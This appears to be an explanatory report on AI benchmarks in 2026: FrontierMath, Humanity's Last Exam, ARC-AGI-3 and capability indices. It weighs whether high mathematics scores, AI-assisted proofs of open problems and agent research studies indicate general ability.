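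On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. The first extended the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. That is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, is still open.

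OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code of about a million lines matched the official problem. They also said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

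Ten days later a rival produced an even more famous result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it the next day.

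The table shows how far checking had got by early December.

| Result | Developer | What others had checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | The Lean proof is public, and Hansen thinks it reflects a solution | The written paper doesn't match the code |
| Kakeya conjecture; Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI | Experts could start studying the released output in late October | No independent confirmation had been reported |
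| Yang–Mills, first half | OpenAI | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matches the problem | The written proof was still unpublished in mid-November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof | Nobody yet fully understood the proof |

In mathematics, at least, the results in the first, third and fourth rows refute the claim that models were only getting better at exam questions, because nobody could have trained a model on the answer to the Riemann hypothesis.

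They are weaker evidence that FrontierMath predicted this. OpenAI said the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026), but that model has no published FrontierMath score. Scores on most other tests were also rising in 2026, so the order of events can't show that FrontierMath in particular was predictive.

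The scale of the effort was also very different. A model taking FrontierMath has a million tokens per problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of work by a single agent.

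People also did the work that exams leave out. The Clay Institute had chosen the problem and stated it exactly. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had seen a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year on that approach, with help from AI models, and in August they proved that a simpler, frictionless version of the equations can break down.

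Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then set its agents to work on all the open ones. Buckmaster, who had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, asked whether the company had trained the model on them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. If the drafts did reach the model, the proof would be weaker evidence that it can find a new approach, much as a leaked question makes a test score less informative.

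OpenAI also decides which results to announce, and a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the agents attempted. A benchmark score includes the failures. Astra's success rate on a fixed set of unsolved problems was far below its score on Tier 4.

### Equal in mathematics, unequal elsewhere

A high score in mathematics is weaker evidence of general ability if models that are good at mathematics are not also good at everything else. One sign that they aren't is that Astra beats three Claude models on Tier 4 but trails them on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2%. OpenAI's launch table allows a wider comparison because it includes tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, and academic tests, such as Terminal-Bench Science.

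| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% | 30.0% |

The two Fable models have the same FrontierMath score, yet the newer one scores almost twice as high on AutomationBench and well over twice as high on Terminal-Bench Science. The last three models' order on FrontierMath is reversed on both of the other tests, so someone who chose among them by FrontierMath score would have picked the worst one for either kind of work.

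Astra leads all three columns, so the tests have something in common. But although it gets almost everything right on research-level mathematics, it fails more than half of the AutomationBench tasks and scores 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test.

OpenAI chose these tests and reported the scores of its competitors' models as well as its own. It also changed Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score twice after publication, once to 78%, so the tie between the two Fable models may not be exact. If the lower figure is right, the newer model would be worse at mathematics and much better at the other tasks, which would strengthen the contrast.

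### Getting simple things right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that reverses the idea behind Humanity's Last Exam. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

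The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related tasks. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But when a model had to succeed consistently on a whole family, with repeated tries at each prompt, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do with retries and what it did consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 points.

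Some drop is inevitable, because a model has more chances to fail when it must be right every time. If errors were independent and each answer had a probability $p$ of being right, a model would pass a family with probability

$$p^{16},$$

assuming four tries at each of the four prompts. (Four answers per family would be too few to explain the results. A model that gets 4% of answers wrong could then fail at most 16% of families, and the weakest of the five failed 19.5%.)

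| Accuracy on a single try | Families passed if errors were independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |

The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. A model with 97% accuracy would give about 65 wrong answers in 2,176 tries. If these were scattered at random, about 52 of the 136 families would contain at least one error. On average, the models got 85.8% of families entirely right, which leaves only about 19 with errors, or roughly one family for every three or four wrong answers.

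Suppose a project has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would finish without a mistake about 22% of the time. A model whose errors cluster in a few weak areas could be dependable on many projects but fail repeatedly on those that involve one of these areas, and its average score wouldn't identify them.

Vision is the main weakness. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. A model could have this weakness and still get a perfect score on a text-only mathematics test.

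Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also looked for tasks on which a failure would seem absurd. This filtering lowers scores, as it does for Humanity's Last Exam, so the 85.8% figure doesn't apply to simple tasks in general. People also make mistakes such as miscounting mugs, so a task that most people can do once is not necessarily one they would get right 16 times out of 16.

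### Research without an answer key

The most direct evidence about research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked on the central questions of two AI papers. Both papers were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The papers' own authors graded the results.

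Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for experiments and full access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about errors, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix.

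The authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first approaches, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded one paper, objected that its agent had tried a few signals without success, then concluded that no useful signal existed.

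AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking their methods.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Sol scored 83% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose problems take specialists weeks. A model can therefore solve most of these problems and still do poor research in another field.

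The study is small, with two papers and five runs, including the pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. A bigger budget alone might not have helped much, because both main runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.

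The difference from the Navier–Stokes effort probably has a lot to do with how easily results can be checked. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so thousands of agents can try different routes and know when one has succeeded. An agent that studies personas has to decide for itself whether its experiment was large enough, whether the result is interesting and when to give up. FrontierMath resembles the proof work because a program checks every answer.

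### Which conclusions the evidence supports

The best-supported inference from a very high FrontierMath score is that the model, or a somewhat stronger one from the same developer, can probably find new results in mathematics if people supply a precise question and a computer can check the work. This inference is narrow, but it would have seemed bold in late 2024, and the critics' view that scores measure only test-taking can't explain that ability.

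The evidence doesn't support inferring AGI from a high mathematics score. Astra's results show that success in mathematics needn't extend to routine professional tasks, and the two rejected papers suggest that it needn't extend to research where the agent must judge its own progress. A high average also doesn't rule out repeated failures on simple tasks. The next model could do better in each of these areas, but researchers would have to test for that directly rather than infer it from a mathematics score.

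A middling score also doesn't show that models are far from producing important research results. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam was about 59%. Anyone who expected such results only after models passed 90% on that exam would have had no warning.

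## Whether renewed, interactive or unsolved tasks last longer

To get around the limits of a fixed exam, some researchers regularly replace the questions or keep them secret. Others put models into unfamiliar games, pose unsolved mathematics problems, or combine many short-lived tests into one scale. These methods may last longer than an exam with a public answer key. But to serve as a canary, a result must also be one that people can name in advance and that still means the same thing when a model achieves it.

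### Replacing and hiding the questions

Alongside the original Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers maintain HLE-Rolling, a version that keeps changing. They spent a year correcting it with internal checks and comments from outside experts. According to Scale AI's results page, the Center for AI Safety released an update on 17 September 2026 in which the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private stock. They want researchers to be able to switch to HLE-Rolling once leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where mistakes in the answer key stop scores from rising.

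These changes make scores hard to compare over time. Suppose a model scores 60% on the original 2,500-question exam. If the organisers swap 250 questions that it always gets right for 250 that it always gets wrong, its score falls to 50%. If they then correct the answer key for 250 other questions, where the model's right answers had been marked wrong, its score returns to 60%, even though a fifth of the exam has changed.

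A canary based on the rolling exam, such as the first score above 85%, would therefore have to specify a dated version, which would make it a fixed test. Each swap also uses up private questions. Once the organisers publish those questions, they can no longer use them to check whether a model has memorised the exam.

Fresh questions don't prevent saturation if they are no harder than the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes LiveCodeBench as continuously collecting new problems from programming contests, yet lists it among the company's legacy tests. New problems stop a model from relying on remembered answers, but a model that can solve most of last year's contest problems can probably solve most of this year's too.

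HLE-Diamond is a smaller, revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. The Center for AI Safety hosts the questions, which suggests it also selected them. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so an evaluator can check whether a model lacks facts or fails to reason with them. Each half has 500 questions, which gives its score a margin of error of about four points. Images appear in 272 questions, about twice the share in the original exam.

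IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. Opus 5.5 had scored 61.4% on the original exam. The gain of about seven points doesn't measure the effect of the revision, because the two tests contain different mixes of questions and Artificial Analysis ran at least some models on only the original's 2,158 text-only questions. HLE-Diamond clearly separates Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its answers are public, so models could memorise them, as they could with the original exam.

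In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60%, a majority for the first time, and cover office work, coding, research-level physics and factual recall.

In the new index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been announced but not yet released. IT之家 concludes that the private tests removed the score inflation that came from developers optimising for public questions.

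The individual results don't fit that explanation well. IT之家 finds the gap most obvious on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science, but Artificial Analysis lists both as public. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The new index changed which skills count as well as which questions are secret, so the wider gap doesn't show what effect secrecy had. The study by Akhtar and colleagues included only four private tests, too few to settle the question.

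Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors. FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half before Epoch AI released its corrections to 42% of the problems.

An index that keeps changing is an even worse early warning than a rolling exam. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below after the January 2026 rebuild. By early September, OpenAI was listing Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and its own GPT-6 Astra at 61.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) then dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and gave more weight to held-out tests. With further changes on 7 September, it put both models at 53. In October's version, Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Astra scored 57.

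If someone had chosen a score of 60 as the milestone to watch for, several models would have passed it by 3 September, but none would have reached it on the scale in use eight weeks later. The index is still useful for its main purpose, comparing the models available at a given time.

### Games that a model must learn on the spot

The ARC-AGI series tests whether a model can work out rules it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

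The ARC Prize Foundation released version 3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, and gives no instructions. The model has to press buttons, watch what happens and work out the rules and the goal. It can't look up the answer, and knowing obscure facts is little help. Developers could still train models on similar games, as they can on imitations of FrontierMath problems.

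*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) compares models with people on whether they complete each environment and how many actions they need. According to the foundation, humans can solve every environment. A person might try a few buttons, see that one opens a door, and finish a level in 20 moves. A model that takes 400 moves to finish the same level has learned far less efficiently.

At release, the best model scored 0.5% on version 3. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. That rise took less than six months, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam took twenty months to rise by a similar amount.

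The table compares three models across the series. The scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, except Astra's 62.7%, which the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% on another |

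GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on version 2, but only about a quarter as high as Opus 5 on version 3. Its skill with grid puzzles evidently didn't carry over to learning an unfamiliar game. Changing the format revealed a weakness that more grid puzzles probably wouldn't have shown.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came on the same day. The foundation obtained the higher score with a harness that uses context-management features OpenAI designed. These features affect what a model can retain from earlier in a long session, which matters in a game where a rule discovered on one level may be needed on the next. OpenAI says the harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and that the changes don't specifically target this test.

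Which score matters depends on the purpose. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. With that harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by about 32 points, not the 70 implied by OpenAI's table. But customers use a model together with its software, so the 99.9% score may be a better guide to what the whole system can do. Anyone who picks a score on this test as an early warning sign also has to specify the harness.

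Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". It also came very close on the others. Its total score was 99.9%, so it earned an average of over 97% of the available credit on those levels, assuming that every level counts equally and none can earn more than full credit.

Version 3 was in one respect a better early warning than Humanity's Last Exam, because its target was easy to understand. People can solve all of the games, so nobody has to guess how well an imaginary expert in every subject would do. Astra met that target, at least with the more favourable harness. The result was good evidence of a new ability to learn unfamiliar games quickly, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the same model failed more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench.

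### Problems that nobody has solved

AI companies' announcements of new theorems often leave out the failed attempts, the cost and how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that such evidence has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". With a benchmark of unsolved problems, researchers can set the list of problems and the budget in advance and report every failure.

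A benchmark of unsolved problems has no answer key, so its builders need another way to recognise a correct solution. Epoch AI has tried two methods. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems whose solutions are objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous search, but anyone can check them by multiplication.

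Epoch AI writes a separate checking program for each problem. This takes a lot of work, and the programs can be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. For some other problems, the program may accept strong numerical evidence instead of a complete proof.

The method also leaves the highest possible score unknown. If a problem asks for an object that doesn't exist, no model can solve it, because the program can't accept a proof that the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%. If scores levelled off at 70%, it would be hard to tell whether the models had reached their own limit or had solved every solvable problem.

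FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by requiring proofs. Its 68 conjectures come from questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

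The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so it can complete the task even if the conjecture is false. A program called Comparator then checks the proof in an isolated environment. It confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without changing a definition to make the statement trivial or adding the conclusion as an assumption. Contributors to an open library maintained by Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. A program translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that the translations matched the original problems.

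Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It could run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any conjectures. It solved two, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247.

The budget was not quite equal because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the evaluators used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, its failed attempts cost between $545 and $572 each. The evaluators corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at those prices, which excluded one that cost $405. Astra might have paced its work differently if it had been given its true budget.

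Astra succeeded in all eight of its further tries on those two problems, though with varying budgets and settings, while the other four models had failed in all eight of their combined tries. If all 16 tries had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all eight successes would be Astra's is about 1 in 13,000.

In all its attempts, including ones with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures. One of them dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Choose $n$ positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, always work, but the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a smaller largest number. Erdős thought that the largest number, $N$, could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved him wrong. For any positive fraction $\varepsilon$, however small, there are such sets with

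$$N\le\varepsilon\,2^n.$$

The best earlier construction had reached a fraction of about 0.22.

The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the benchmark run. The evaluators also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. Spending more helped, but most of the conjectures were well beyond this model at these budgets.

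The scores may understate mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. First Proof avoided this problem in its second round by having thirty experts judge 39 written submissions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The experts could also assess novelty and clarity, but a panel has to grade new submissions for every new model, whereas Comparator can check any number of proofs.

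Epoch AI's plan to drop conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff has the same effect as the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam. If all five solved conjectures were removed, Astra would score zero on the remaining 63, because the ones it solved would be gone. A later model that scored 3% on the shorter list would have done something harder than Astra did in scoring 3% on the full list.

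There is a strong case for using unsolved problems as an early warning of AI progress in mathematics. The list is public, nobody can have memorised the answers at the start, and a checked proof leaves little room for argument. But solving a particular conjecture would be a clearer sign than the percentage of problems solved. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it would be surprising if one idea solved all seven, but if it did, the score would jump by about ten percentage points.

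A single conjecture is a risky test because nobody knows how hard it is until someone solves it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. They also note that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and its scores give no information about work outside mathematics.

### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes for granted that tests get used up. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, so a new test can take over when an old one saturates. The method comes from item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It relates a model's expected score on a test to three quantities:

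$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit a large table of scores, even if most models have taken only some of the tests.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have $a=0.2$, and the easy test has an assigned difficulty of 140, which fixes the scale. The first model in the table scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty, at 150. It scored 12% on the hard test, so its capability is 10 points below that test's difficulty, which must be 160.

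| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking model | 88% | 12% | 150 |
| Model A | 73% | Not taken | 145 |
| Model B | Not taken | 27% | 155 |

Model B is 10 points more capable than model A, although A scores far higher on its test and the two have no test in common. A is 5 points above the difficulty of an easy test, while B is 5 points below the difficulty of a test that is 20 points harder. This comparison depends on the statistical model that links the tests, so an index needs plenty of overlap between old and new tests.

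Epoch AI's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. The highest score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It rose about as fast while Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from mostly unsolved to saturated as it did in the year before.

The formula helps explain how steady progress can saturate a test so quickly. With the slope in the example, a model needs about 22 more points of capability to go from 10% to 90% on a single test, which takes roughly eighteen months at 15 points a year. A flatter slope would make that rise take longer, while a harder test with the same slope would only delay its start.

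The index still needs new tests. A model with a capability of 180 should score 98% on the example's hard test, and one with 190 should score more than 99%, so a few faulty questions would hide the difference between them. This simple form of the formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 15% of a test's questions, and a model gets no credit for those but solves 95% of the rest. It would score 81%, and on the example's scale, using the formula without allowing for the errors would underestimate its capability by about 7.5 points.

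Refitting Epoch AI's index also changes old scores, but by much less than the changes to Artificial Analysis' index did. Epoch AI lists o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its own long-term scale, the Progress Index, which covers major language models released since November 2022. IT之家 reports that the new scale's design draws on Epoch AI's method.

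A score of 180 on Epoch AI's index could serve as an early warning sign. If the trend of the past two years continued, a model would reach it in the second half of 2027, whichever tests were in use by then. But the scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so 180 has no meaning until someone translates it into expected scores on particular tests.

Ranking models by a single number also means assuming that the more capable model should do better on every test. Claude Fable 5 beats Claude Opus 5 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath but loses to it on AutomationBench. No pair of capability scores can reproduce both results, so the index has to average them. If most of the index's tests measured mathematics and coding, a model could score above 180 through gains in those two fields while its other abilities barely improved.
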